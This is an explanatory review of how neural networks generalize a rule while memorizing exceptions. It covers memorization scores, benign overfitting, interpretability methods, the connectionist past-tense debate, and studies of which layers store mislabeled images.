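# Networks that generalize a rule while memorizing its exceptions

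## Rules, exceptions and what it means to store one

A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers that determine its answers. Networks often learn a rule and apply it to inputs they have never seen. They can also memorize exceptions, which are particular inputs whose answers break the rule. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) gives the example of a language model that turns "jump" into "jumped" by rule and "go" into "went" from memory. In the long-running past-tense debate, linguists and cognitive scientists disagree about whether rules and exceptions need separate mechanisms.

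Suppose a network trains on eighty of the hundred sums from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, and four of the eighty have wrong answers, including 3 + 4 = 9. The rule is addition, which gives the right output for most inputs, including the twenty sums held back from training. A network that gets those twenty right generalizes. The four wrong sums are exceptions, which are training examples whose required output differs from what the rule gives.

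It is also a mislabeled example, since someone replaced its correct label with a wrong one, and four such lines in eighty amount to 5% label noise. An irregular example breaks the rule but is still correct, like "went" in English. The sums would have one too if their makers always wrote "dozen" for 6 + 6. An atypical example follows the rule but looks so unlike the rest that the network gets it right only after training on it. VI + II = 8 might be one if no other sum used Roman numerals. Such an example is an exception only in the loose sense that the network does not learn it from the other examples.

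### The parts of a network

A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, transforms the total and passes it on. In image networks, a "neuron" often means a whole channel, a group of units that apply one small filter across the picture. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) uses the word this way. Training starts from random weights. It then compares the network's outputs with the required ones and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this many thousands of times. Weight decay adds a penalty on large weights. It is one form of regularization, which means any pressure toward simpler solutions.

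Most language models are transformers, which read their input as a sequence of pieces, here "3", "+", "4" and "=". At each position a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer adds to that list instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step for layer ℓ as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)),

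where h is the stream and h′ is the stream once attention has made its addition. Attention heads carry information between positions: a head working at "=" can fetch the 3 and the 4. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) then transforms each position separately. According to Barez and colleagues, attention mostly routes information, while MLP blocks often retrieve facts, which makes the MLP blocks an obvious place to look for 3 + 4 = 9. The same survey warns that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so there may be no neuron that belongs to this one sum.

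### Two definitions of memorization

Addition gives 7 for 3 + 4, so a network that answers 9 must have learned it from that one line of its training data. This suggests the working definition of memorization that is easiest to test, which is that the network fits a label the rule cannot produce. The test needs only one training run, but it can't show whether the network memorized VI + II = 8, because the rule also gives 8.

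Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proposed a definition that covers both cases. For a training method A, a training set S and its i-th example, with input x and label y,

mem(A, S, i) = Pr(h(x) = y, for h trained on S) − Pr(h(x) = y, for h trained on S without example i).

Here h is the trained network, and the probabilities are taken over the random parts of training, such as the starting weights. Suppose we train 100 networks on all eighty sums and another 100 with 3 + 4 = 9 left out. If 98 of the first group answer 9 and one of the second group does, the score is 0.98 − 0.01 = 0.97. For an ordinary sum such as 2 + 6 = 8, all 100 networks trained with it might answer correctly, as might 96 of the 100 trained without it, giving a score of 0.04. The Roman sum might score 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. Feldman regards a label as memorized when its score exceeds some fixed value,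 such as 0.5.

The score describes a training method and a data set, so it cannot show where a particular network stores the answer. It can also miss memorization when examples are repeated. If 3 + 4 = 9 appeared twice, deleting one copy would hardly change anything, and the score would fall near zero although the networks still recalled the 9. This matters for verbatim memorization, in which a language model continues a training passage word for word, because popular passages occur many times. In *SoK*, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) reject the view, common in older work, that memorization is the same as overfitting, the gap between performance on training data and on new data. They do so partly because the gap is an average and cannot identify any one memorized example.

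### The random-label experiments

Classical learning theory guarantees that success on the training data predicts success on new data if the set of functions a method can learn is simple enough. This guarantee did not obviously apply to large networks because they are overparameterized, meaning they have enough adjustable weights to fit every training label, even wrong ones. It could still apply if training only ever reached a small, simple subset of the functions the weights could express.

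In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed that networks that generalize well can also memorize random labels. They replaced all the training labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, with random ones and trained standard networks with unchanged settings. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.6 million weights, fitted 100% of the random labels and scored 9.78% on test images, about what guessing would give. The same design also fitted all the true labels, but then scored between 86% and 89% on the test. On ImageNet, which has over a million pictures in a thousand categories, a larger Inception fitted 95.2% of random labels. Explicit regularization did not account for the difference in test scores, since the small Inception still reached 85.75% on true labels without weight decay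 or any other explicit regularizer.

The intermediate condition in Zhang and colleagues' experiments is more informative about rules with exceptions. They randomized each label with probability p and varied p from 0 to 1. The networks fitted the corrupted training set perfectly every time, but test error rose steadily with p until it reached the level of guessing. So the networks learned what regularity was left while also memorizing the noise.

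The networks do not refute any theorem, because they do not meet the conditions under which the classical guarantee holds, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. Many newer accounts hold that, among all the perfect fits, training tends to find simple ones. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that these accounts assume a connection between the simplicity of an individual solution and good generalization that no theorem establishes. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that simple linear models reproduce much of the behavior and that decades-old frameworks can explain it.

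### Why memorizing rare cases can pay

Feldman's paper also explains why a good learner might memorize at all. It treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. For example, "bird" covers many species, seen from many angles. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so a training set of n examples will contain only one example of many of them. If such a subpopulation makes up roughly 1/n of all data, memorizing its one example helps the learner classify later members, which improves overall accuracy by roughly 1/n. If the subpopulation is far rarer, memorizing gains almost nothing. The learner cannot tell from one example which case it is in, so it has to memorize both kinds to benefit from the useful ones.

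Feldman quantifies this for a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common item has frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 samples, about 17% of the samples are the only one from their subpopulation. A learner that does not fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the best achievable error of around 15%.

The argument gives a network reason to memorize VI + II = 8, which may be its only example of Roman numerals, but not 3 + 4 = 9, because dozens of similar sums point to 7. Feldman says that memorizing a wrong label among so many similar examples is unnecessary and can do harm. On this account, networks still memorize such labels because people have tuned training methods on data where fitting every example helps.

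Testing the theory directly would take millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and gave each example a memorization score by comparing the networks trained on it with those that were not. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images scored 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, while removing an equally large random set lowered it by 2.6. They also found 1,641 pairs in which one memorized training image clearly raised accuracy on one test image. On CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, removing the training images in such pairs lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%, and nearly all of the drop came from the paired test images.

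This is good evidence that memorized examples help, though it is somewhat weakened because the strongest pairs were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from one series. More than 80% of the pairs were weaker than that. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, questions how far the theoretical settings apply to typical data sets. By contrast, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare cases can also help with new combinations of them.

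Feldman and Zhang's study also contains an early clue about where networks memorize. They took a network trained on all of CIFAR-100, froze every layer except the last, and retrained that layer on random subsets. Then 38 images had memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The frozen layers had already placed the memorized images close to others with the same label, so the last layer had little left to memorize.

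### Benign overfitting

How can a wrong answer sit in a network without spoiling the answers around it? Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked this out for a model simple enough to solve. It has more weights than examples, so many settings fit the data perfectly, and they study the one with the smallest weights. Write X for the inputs and suppose the labels are y = Xθ* + ε, with θ* the true rule and ε the errors. The solution is

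θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Xθ* + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε,

a part that comes from the rule plus a part that comes from the errors. The error part does little harm on new inputs if and only if the data offer many more directions of slight variation than there are examples. The errors can then spread thinly over directions that hardly matter for prediction. In the toy case, the network's answers would follow addition everywhere except for a narrow spike at 3 + 4.

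Real networks do not quite achieve this. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022), Mallinar, Simon and colleagues trained an image network to tell animals from vehicles, using progressively larger training sets in which a share of the labels had been flipped. Test error rose with the share of flipped labels, and more data did not bring it down to zero. They call such overfitting tempered. When training was stopped early, before the networks fit the noise, their behavior was benign. The theory is also far less developed beyond linear regression, according to *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025). A clean division between rule and exceptions in a trained network therefore has to be tested for rather than assumed.

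### Ablation, patching and probes

Ablating part of a network means switching it off, by setting its activity to zero or to its average, to see which outputs change. Suppose that ablating one neuron changes the answer to 3 + 4 from 9 to 7 and leaves the other sums alone. The 9 depends on that neuron, but the neuron may only relay a signal to wherever the wrong answer is stored. If ablating a part changes nothing, that is also only weak evidence that the part normally plays no role. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes backup parts that take over when the usual ones fail, which in one study made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

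Activation patching replaces the activity of one part of a network with that part's activity from another input or another model. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this by copying activity from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" and checking whether the answer changes from Rome to Paris. With the sums, one could test whether a block is sufficient to produce the exception by copying its activity from 3 + 4 into a run on 3 + 5 and checking whether the answer becomes 9. Copying in the opposite direction and checking whether the 9 disappears tests whether the block is necessary.

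Heimersheim and Nanda show that these two tests can disagree. If the network needs parts A and B together to produce the 9, copying A alone has no effect, but disrupting A alone destroys the answer. If either part is enough, copying A alone produces the 9, but disrupting A alone doesn't destroy it. Patching also shows only what differs between the chosen inputs, so comparing 3 + 4 with 3 + 5 doesn't show how the network handles the 3.

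*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that patching one direction in a layer's activity can change the output even when the model does not normally use that direction. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that causal tracing, a form of patching, gave no guidance on which layer to edit in order to change a fact. Overwriting a memory at some layer therefore does not show that the memory was stored there.

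A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict some property from a network's internal activity. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its shortcomings. A probe might recover the true sum, 7, from the middle layers of a network that answers 9. The 7 is then available in those layers, but later layers may not use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could predict properties well above chance even when those properties were random noise with respect to the network's task. A large probe may also learn the task on its own, an objection that *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) credits to Hewitt and Liang. In this example, the probe would read the 3 and the 4 and add them.

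### Three possible arrangements

Several internal designs would let a network answer 3 + 4 with 9 and still add other pairs correctly. In one, addition and lookup are separate mechanisms with a switch between them. When the switch detects the pair 3 and 4, it routes the problem to the lookup, and addition either does not run or does not affect the output. Damaging the switch should then restore the answer 7, and damaging the lookup should leave the network with no sensible answer to 3 + 4.

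In another design, the network always computes the rule and then overrides it for exceptions. For the exception 3 + 4 = 9, addition still gives the answer 7 a score of, say, 6, but another component adds 10 to the score for the answer 9, so the network outputs 9. Ablating that component makes the network output 7. The residual stream suits this design because it sums contributions. The linear model of benign overfitting is an example, with one term for the rule and one for the errors.

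The remaining possibility is that the network uses the same computation for the rule and the exception. The neurons that handle 3 + 5 and 2 + 4 also produce the exception's answer, 9, through small adjustments across many weights, and recalling it uses the rule's intermediate steps. Any ablation that removed the exception would then also damage correct sums.

A single experiment will rarely decide between these explanations. If the 7 reappears after ablation, the network may have been overriding it, or the ablation may have broken a switch that turns addition off. Finding the 7 with a probe while the network answers 9 is evidence against such a switch, but the 7 might be a leftover that nothing downstream uses. Patching can test this by replacing the internal 7 with an 8, ablating the part that pushes for 9, and checking whether the network then answers 8. If ablation also damages correct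 sums, the rule and the exceptions may still have separate mechanisms that run through the same neurons. The network may also handle its four wrong sums in different ways.

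## Irregular verbs and irregularly spelled words in network models

Much of the past-tense debate concerns one small network. Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, trained it to turn the sound of a verb into the sound of its past tense.

Children learn the English past tense in three rough stages. At first they use a few common past tenses, most of them irregular, and get them right. Then they pick up the regular pattern, adding "-ed" to invented verbs such as "rick" and starting to say "goed" or "wented" instead of "went". Over several years they return to the correct irregular forms. Many researchers took "goed" as evidence that the child had worked out a rule. Rumelhart and McClelland wanted to show that a network could go through the same stages without containing an explicit rule, much as a honeycomb gets its regular shape from balls of wax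 pressing on one another.

### The 1986 network

The network has 460 input units and 460 output units, with no layer between them. Every input connects to every output, which makes 211,600 weights. Each unit stands for a combination of features of three neighboring sounds. One unit, for example, switches on when a vowel stands between two consonants that block the air in the mouth, as in "came". Verbs that sound alike share many active units, so what the network learns about "sing" affects its output for "ring".

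Output unit i adds up the weights from all active inputs to get a total, netᵢ, and switches on with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(netᵢ − θᵢ)/T)),

where θᵢ is the unit's threshold and T sets how random its response is. If the unit stays off when it should be on, training adds one to every weight that reaches it from an active input and takes one off the threshold. If the unit comes on wrongly, training does the reverse.

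Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, for ten passes. They then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained on all 420 for another 190 passes. Performance on the common irregular verbs fell immediately, and until about the thirtieth pass, the network favored forms like "gived" over "gave". The correct forms then recovered, and by the end of training the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs. Forms like "wented" became more common relative to forms like "goed" as training went on, which also happens in children.

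### Seventeen regular patterns and one exception

The model has so many weights that it is hard to see which ones store "went", so Rumelhart and McClelland also trained a version with eight inputs and eight outputs. Each input pattern has one active unit from 1–3, one from 4–6, and one from 7–8. The rule is to copy the first two and switch 7 with 8, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. Seventeen of the eighteen possible patterns follow the rule, and the exception, 1-4-7, maps to itself.

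The small network first learned the exception, 1-4-7, together with one regular pattern. When training moved on to all eighteen patterns, it began to swap the 7 in the exception as well, and after forty passes it still did so more than half the time. It started to accommodate the exception only once it made very few mistakes on the regular patterns. After 500 passes it got nearly everything right.

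It did this by making the weights from inputs 1 and 4 to output 7 strongly positive, and by adjusting other weights so that similar patterns did not go wrong. Some round numbers show how this can work. Suppose output 7 receives +20 from inputs 1 and 4, −20 from inputs 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7, and +60 from input 8, and comes on when the total is above zero. Then

- 1-4-7 gives 20 + 20 − 20 = +20, so the unit comes on, as the exception requires;
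- 1-5-7 gives 20 − 20 − 20 = −20, so it stays off, as the rule requires;
- 2-5-8 gives −20 − 20 + 60 = +20, so it comes on, as the rule requires.

These weights also produce the correct output for the other fifteen patterns, and reversing their signs gives suitable weights for output 8. No weight here is used only for the exception, because each connection it uses also carries signals for regular patterns.

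Rumelhart and McClelland consider defining what such a network stores for an item as the difference between the weights it needs with the item and the weights it needs without it. This resembles Feldman's comparison of networks trained with and without an example. Under this definition, what the network stores for an item depends on everything else it has learned. The weights that produced 1-4-7 in the first phase no longer did so once the regular patterns were added. Rumelhart and McClelland think the same is true of verbs, and that the weights do not represent irregular forms "in any separable way".

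### The case for a rule and a memory

Pinker and Prince (1988), in *On Language and Connectionism*, defended the older view that speakers form the past tense with two mechanisms: a rule that adds "-ed" to any verb stem, whatever it sounds like, and a memory that lists the irregular forms. If the memory contains a form for the verb, that form blocks the rule.

Their most concrete objection is that the network failed, by their count, on 24 (33%) of 72 regular verbs that were not in its training data. It gave no clear answer for six, including "jump" and "pump". It produced "membled" as the past tense of "mail" and "toureder" for "tour", and it added the past-tense ending twice to several verbs, as in "typeded". By Rumelhart and McClelland's more generous count of the same outputs, the correct form was among the network's clear answers for 60 of the 72 verbs, although a wrong form competed with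 it in twelve of those cases. On either count, the network does worse than an adult speaker.

Other objections concern what the network can represent. It receives only sounds, so it has to give "ring" and "wring" the same past tense, although English has "rang" and "wrung". It also has no general representation of a stem, and instead ties the regular ending to the particular sounds of the verbs in its training set. According to Pinker and Prince, it could learn to reverse the sounds of every word, which no human language does, as easily as it could learn to keep them in order.

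Pinker and Prince also traced the network's "goed" stage to its training schedule. The share of regular verbs in the training data jumped from 20% to about 80% exactly when the network's performance on irregular verbs began to fall. In the records of children's speech that Pinker and Prince checked, about half of the verbs each child used were regular at every stage, with no jump before the errors began.

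The last objection seriously weakens the network as an account of how children learn the past tense. It matters less for the question of storage, since the network stored both the regular pattern and the exceptions in one set of weights. The trouble with sounds comes partly from one particular way of coding them. In a later reply to questions about their work, Pinker and Prince wrote that they had never claimed such networks are in principle unable to learn the past-tense rule. They wanted to know which theory is true of people.

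Thirty years later, Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, applied an encoder-decoder to the problem. This network reads a verb and then writes out its past tense, one sound at a time. It preserves the order of sounds and doesn't need to encode them as triples. They report that it overcomes most of the 1988 criticisms without simplifying the task.

Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, examined more closely how the same model handles invented verbs. The model's fit to human answers varied from one training run to the next. Even when the runs were pooled, with each treated as one participant, the fit was worse than that of an older rule-based model. The two results are compatible, since one modern network can learn both the regular pattern and the irregular verbs while its guesses about new verbs may still differ from a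 speaker's.

### How one network reads "pint"

English spelling raises the same issue, and researchers examined the inside of the network in this case. "Pint" breaks the usual correspondence between letters and sounds that "mint" follows. Dual-route theories hold that readers apply rules to regular words and to invented ones such as "rint", and look up exceptions in a separate store. In *Understanding Normal and Impaired Word Reading* (1996), Plaut, McClelland and colleagues trained networks that each read both regular words and exceptions correctly, and read invented words about as well as skilled readers.

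They explain why "pint" is difficult with a simpler network, whose weights only record how often letters and sounds occur together. The weight from a letter to a sound is

w = ε(N⁺ − N⁻),

where ε is the learning rate, N⁺ is the number of training words that have both the letter and the sound, and N⁻ is the number that have the letter without the sound. For an initial "p" and its usual sound, N⁺ is large and N⁻ is small, so the weight is strongly positive. For the letter "i" and the long vowel of "pint", all the words like "mint" make N⁻ much larger than N⁺. The consonants would have to tip the balance, but the same consonants appear in "punt" and "pant" and must leave those vowels alone. To solve this, a network needs training that corrects its errors. It also needs hidden units, which lie between input and output and can respond to combinations of letters.

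Plaut and colleagues removed hidden units to test whether the network had split them into two groups, one for regular words and one for exceptions. They called a unit important for a word if removing it raised the total error on that word by more than 0.1. Units that were important for many exceptions also tended to be important for many similarly spelled invented words, with a correlation of 0.71. If the network had reserved some units for exceptions, those units should have mattered little for invented words. The correlation is not perfect, so some units may still contribute more to one kind of word than to the other.

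Plaut and colleagues also turned down the activity of one group of letters at a time until the network mispronounced part of the word. In regular words, each part of the pronunciation depended almost entirely on its own letters. In exceptions, this was still true of the consonants, but the vowel depended more on the surrounding consonants than on the vowel letter. They describe "pint" as three-quarters regular because the network uses the usual letter-sound correspondences for p, n and t. They suggest that hidden units responding to larger groups of letters override the vowel's usual sound at the output.

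The override also affects other inputs. For 43 invented words that resemble only words with regular pronunciations, the network departed from the expected pronunciation 3 times. For 43 others that resemble some irregular words, it did so 16 times, for example by rhyming "grook" with "book". Plaut and colleagues consider all but one of the 16 acceptable, given the words the network had learned. Even so, the irregular words it had learned clearly changed how it read new ones. In benign overfitting, by contrast, a wrong label would affect only the predictions for inputs very close to the mislabeled example.

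### Evidence from damage

Brain damage can impair a person's use of one kind of word but not another. People with surface dyslexia can read invented words but regularize exceptions, saying "sue" for "sew", while people with phonological dyslexia can read familiar words but not invented ones. Brain damage can also affect regular and irregular past tenses differently, as Tyler, De Mornay Davies and colleagues note in *Dissociations in processing past tense morphology*. When each of two abilities can fail while the other survives, psychologists call this a double dissociation, and many have taken it as evidence of two mechanisms. According to McClelland and Patterson in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, one of the main points on which the two accounts make opposite predictions is whether damage can impair the rule system separately.

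A double dissociation does not prove two mechanisms, as the eight-unit example shows. Cutting the connection from input 1 to output 7 reduces the total for the exception, 1-4-7, to zero, so the answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, while all seventeen regular patterns stay correct. Cutting the connection from input 8 to output 7 leaves the exception intact but disrupts eight of the nine patterns that contain an 8. The two cuts have opposite effects even though the network has a single layer of weights and processes every pattern the same way.

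In 1999 Marc Joanisse and Mark Seidenberg produced such a dissociation in a larger model of English verbs, which represents both how a verb sounds and what it means. An invented verb has no meaning, so the network has to form its past tense from sound alone, and damage to the sound units impairs invented verbs most. The sound of "go" does not predict "went", so irregular verbs rely more on the meaning units, which identify the verb, and damage to those units impairs irregular verbs most. They obtained this pattern only by adding noise to the meaning units, so it depends partly on the kind of damage.

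Plaut and colleagues found that damaging their network of letters and sounds gave only a limited account of surface dyslexia. A network that learned to read aloud with support from word meanings accounted for it better. With that support, the path from letters to sounds does not have to learn every exception, and if the support is lost, the path regularizes the exceptions it never fully learned.

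In *Broca's area and inflectional morphology*, global damage to a network with a single mechanism for all verbs caused a selective loss of irregular forms. German speakers with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, show a comparable deficit. Irregular forms may therefore be lost first simply because they are more fragile, even if the damage doesn't target a particular part. Patients also relearn after an injury, which further complicates the evidence. In *Exploring the impact of plasticity-related recovery after brain damage*, Welbourne and Lambon Ralph damaged a copy of Plaut and colleagues' model and then retrained it to find out whether relearning contributes to the pattern seen in patients.

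A defender of two mechanisms can reply that the sound and meaning pathways are just two routes renamed. This objection has some merit, since Plaut and colleagues describe a graded division of labor and acknowledge similarities with dual-route theory. Unlike the classical routes, however, both pathways can contribute to any word, and neither applies explicit rules or looks words up in a list. An ablation that removes only exceptions would be consistent with either account.

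### Exceptions that resemble one another

Irregular words are rarely as arbitrary as random labels. Many irregular verbs belong to families that form the past tense in the same way, such as "sing/sang" and "ring/rang", or "keep/kept" and "sleep/slept". "Kept" also retains the consonants of "keep" and ends in a "t" sound, as "walked" does. "Went" is an extreme case because it shares no sounds with "go". Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) use the term quasiregularity for this mixture of pattern and exception.

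The 1986 network used these families. Just after the 410 verbs were added to its training set, it got about 90 of the 460 output features wrong on irregular verbs that do not change at all, such as "hit", and about 123 on verbs that change their vowel. It had never seen "weep" or "cling", but its answers included "wept" and "clung" as well as "weeped" and "clinged". It also gave "slept" as the past tense of "slip". By Feldman's definition, "wept" should have a lower memorization score than "went", because a network has some chance of producing "wept" without having trained on it.

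Pinker and Prince accept that the families exist but explain them by memory. People remember lists more easily when the items resemble one another, so an irregular verb is more likely to survive if it is common or belongs to a family. They also point out that resemblance does not determine the past tense. "Blow" and "grow" become "blew" and "grew", but "flow" and "glow" are regular. "Ring", "wring" and "bring" rhyme, but their past tenses are "rang", "wrung" and "brought". So even a speaker who knows the families has to remember which past tense each verb takes.

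There is evidence that networks handle "mint" and "pint" with the same units. A network can use mostly the same processing for both words because they mostly follow the same correspondences between spelling and sound. A random wrong label doesn't belong to a group of similar exceptions, and nothing about a picture of a frog helps a network learn that its label is "truck". The evidence from words therefore applies only weakly to mislabeled images.

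### Word formation in language models

Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut found it unclear who had won the past-tense debate. Researchers now ask a similar question about large language models. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) examines how these models turn adjectives into nouns like "selfishness" and "availability". English is more variable here than in the past tense, so a general rule and a comparison with similar known words can more easily give different answers.

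The researchers fitted two cognitive models, one that learns rules and one that generalizes by analogy, to the language model's training data. They then compared each model's predictions with the language model's choices. They conclude that analogy plays a bigger role in how language models generalize linguistically than people had thought.

The method compares answers, so it cannot show where a language model stores an irregular form. Analogical behavior also does not imply that the model stores each word separately. Rumelhart and McClelland's network generalized from similar verbs too, but it stored all the verbs in the same weights. If language models work this way, the same process produces regular and irregular forms, and an exception is a word whose own training has to outweigh the training on similar words.

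## Mislabeled images and sentences: which layers hold them

If a network answers "truck" for a picture of a frog because of one wrong training label, that label has left some trace in the weights. Many researchers have expected to find it in the last few layers, because the early layers of an image network pick up general features that many classes share, while later layers respond to more specific ones. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) still takes this view. Its method for finding wrong labels in training data uses intermediate layers because later ones are more likely to overfit.

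### Prediction depth

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measured the layer at which a network's answer for an image settles. They ran the training set through a trained network and recorded the activity after each layer. To classify an image at a given layer, they found the 30 training images with the most similar activity there and took a vote among their labels. The image's prediction depth is the first layer where this vote matches the network's final answer and continues to match it in every later layer. If the votes after layers 1 to 6 are frog, frog, truck, frog, truck, truck, and the network answers "truck", the prediction depth is 5.

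Clear examples of a class had small depths, while mislabeled or confusing ones had large depths. In one experiment, Baldock and colleagues randomized 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and trained VGG16, a standard image network. For the mislabeled images, the vote favored the true class in early layers and switched to the wrong label in later ones. During training, the network also classified these images by their true class first and learned the wrong labels afterwards.

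The vote shows only roughly where a label is stored. The frog's own label counts for at most one vote in 30, so the result changes to "truck" only once the network has placed the frog among many images labeled "truck". The layers that start moving it there don't change the result.

The training method also affects how deep in the network an answer forms, so a late answer can have causes other than memorization. When Baldock and colleagues trained VGG16 to tell horses from deer, without deliberately corrupting any labels, changing the error measure and optimizer made the network separate the classes only in its very last layers.

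### Separating the classes, and rewinding one layer

Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, reached the late-layer view by another route. They randomly reassigned half the labels in CIFAR-100 and trained several networks until they had memorized nearly all of them. At any layer, the images of one class form a cloud of points, and the researchers measured how easily flat boundaries separate these clouds. Their measure is the capacity

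α = P/N,

where N is the number of dimensions and P is the largest number of clouds that a flat boundary can usually still divide into two randomly chosen groups. A higher capacity means better separated classes.

The mislabeled images were grouped into clouds in two ways, by true class and by assigned label. When test accuracy peaked during training, the true classes became easier to separate from layer to layer, while the assigned labels stayed near the lowest possible capacity, a measure of separability, in every layer. By the end of training, the assigned labels had also become separable, but only in the last layers, where the true classes had become harder to separate, while the early layers had hardly changed.

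They then took the fully trained VGG16 and reset the weights of a single layer to their values from an earlier epoch (one pass through the training data). Resetting the last convolutional layer, which applies small filters across the picture, brought test accuracy back to more than 90% of its earlier peak, but resetting an early layer did not. The three layers after the last convolutional layer kept their final weights, so they cannot have been enough on their own to cause the drop in accuracy.

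This is better evidence than a vote because it comes from changing the network and measuring the effect. But the effect is measured on new images with correct labels, and a network may improve on those and still classify the frog as a truck.

It is also unclear why late layers should differ from early ones. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* attributes the difference to gradients, which give the direction and size of the change that training makes to each weight. It argues that gradients shrink as they pass back through the network, so wrong labels disturb the early layers less. But Stephenson and colleagues measured the gradients in their networks and found that those in the early layers did not vanish.

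Their own analysis explains when memorization happens. For the weight from neuron β to class α in the last layer, the part of the gradient that depends on the labels is

−⟨P(α|x) (φ_β(x) − φ̄_β)⟩,

where P(α|x) is 1 if image x has label α and 0 otherwise, φ_β(x) is the neuron's activity, φ̄_β is its average over all images, and the angle brackets take the mean over the training set. Real trucks excite some neurons more than the average image does, so their contributions add up. Images that received the label "truck" at random are a random sample of everything, so at the start of training their contributions nearly cancel. The network therefore learns the rule first. Much the same argument applies to the other layers, so it gives no reason for the exceptions to end up in the last ones.

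### Gradients from clean and mislabeled images

Maini and colleagues tested the late-layer view with three experiments. They used two convolutional networks, ResNet-9 and the larger ResNet-50, and a small vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. The training sets were CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographed house numbers), usually with 10% of the images mislabeled.

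In gradient accounting, the researchers computed each layer's gradient separately for the clean and mislabeled images. The mislabeled images, a tenth of the total, contributed about as much as all the clean images together, and no layer stood out as receiving more from the mislabeled images than from the clean ones. Even when only 1% of the labels were wrong, the mislabeled images contributed only slightly less than the rest. The researchers also measured the cosine similarity between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The similarity stayed below −0.75 in every layer for most of epochs 10 to 30, when, by their account, the memorization occurred.

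Maini and colleagues conclude that learning the wrong labels works against learning the right ones, so the overfitting may not be benign. But part of the pattern would appear under any division of the data into two groups. Once a layer has almost stopped changing, the gradients from the two groups must add up to nearly zero, so they are about equal in size and opposite in direction. Gradients also show where training would change the network, which need not be where the memorized labels end up stored.

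### Rewinding and retraining single layers

Maini and colleagues also rewound single layers, but checked whether the network still gave mislabeled images the wrong labels it had been trained on. Accuracy on those labels had stayed below 20% until the 30th epoch of training. Yet rewinding one of the final layers to its state before then had little effect on these images. The layers that did matter varied. In ResNet-50, the third block of layers mattered most on CIFAR-10 and the fourth on MNIST. The same layers also tended to matter for clean images, so rewinding them may have impaired the network as a whole.

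This is evidence against a general claim that networks memorize wrong labels in their last layers. It does not directly contradict Stephenson and colleagues, who randomized half the labels in a 100-class dataset and measured something else.

Maini and colleagues reset one layer at a time to its starting weights, froze the others, and trained the reset layer on clean images only. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabeled images their wrong labels, even though the retrained layer had never trained on those images.

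If the earlier layers already give the mislabeled frog almost the same activity as a real truck, any last layer that learns to recognize real trucks will also output "truck" for the frog. In that case, the other layers hold enough information to produce the wrong label, so the reset layer is redundant. This fits Feldman and Zhang's finding that retraining only the last layer left little for it to memorize.

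Failing the test proves much less. Suppose the frog's activity is unlike that of any clean image. Then many settings of the reset layer will classify the clean images equally well, but only some will produce the label "truck" for the frog. Training may find one that doesn't, whether or not the original layer held the label.

When the fifth layer of the ResNet-9 trained on MNIST was retrained, accuracy on the mislabeled digits rose above 70%, then fell below 10% by the end. The frozen layers had not changed, so they still held enough information to recover most of the wrong labels. Someone who saw only the final accuracy might conclude that the fifth layer stored those labels. Maini and colleagues explain this, but in an appendix they still describe layers 4 and 5 as important for memorizing mislabeled images, which the test cannot show.

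The researchers reset one layer at a time, so a layer that held the label could still look redundant if another layer could make up for its loss.

They repeated all three experiments with atypical images instead of wrong labels. They counted an image as atypical if, according to an existing estimate, networks trained without it would get it right less than half the time. The gradients and the rewinding again pointed to no particular layer. Whichever layer they retrained on typical images alone, the network at some point classified all the atypical ones correctly, so every layer passed the retraining test. This is slightly weaker evidence than a pass with wrong labels, because the rule itself gives the right answer for an atypical image, so a retrained layer could get some of them right by learning the rule.

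From a separate search for individual neurons, Maini and colleagues conclude that each wrong label depends on a few neurons scattered over several layers.

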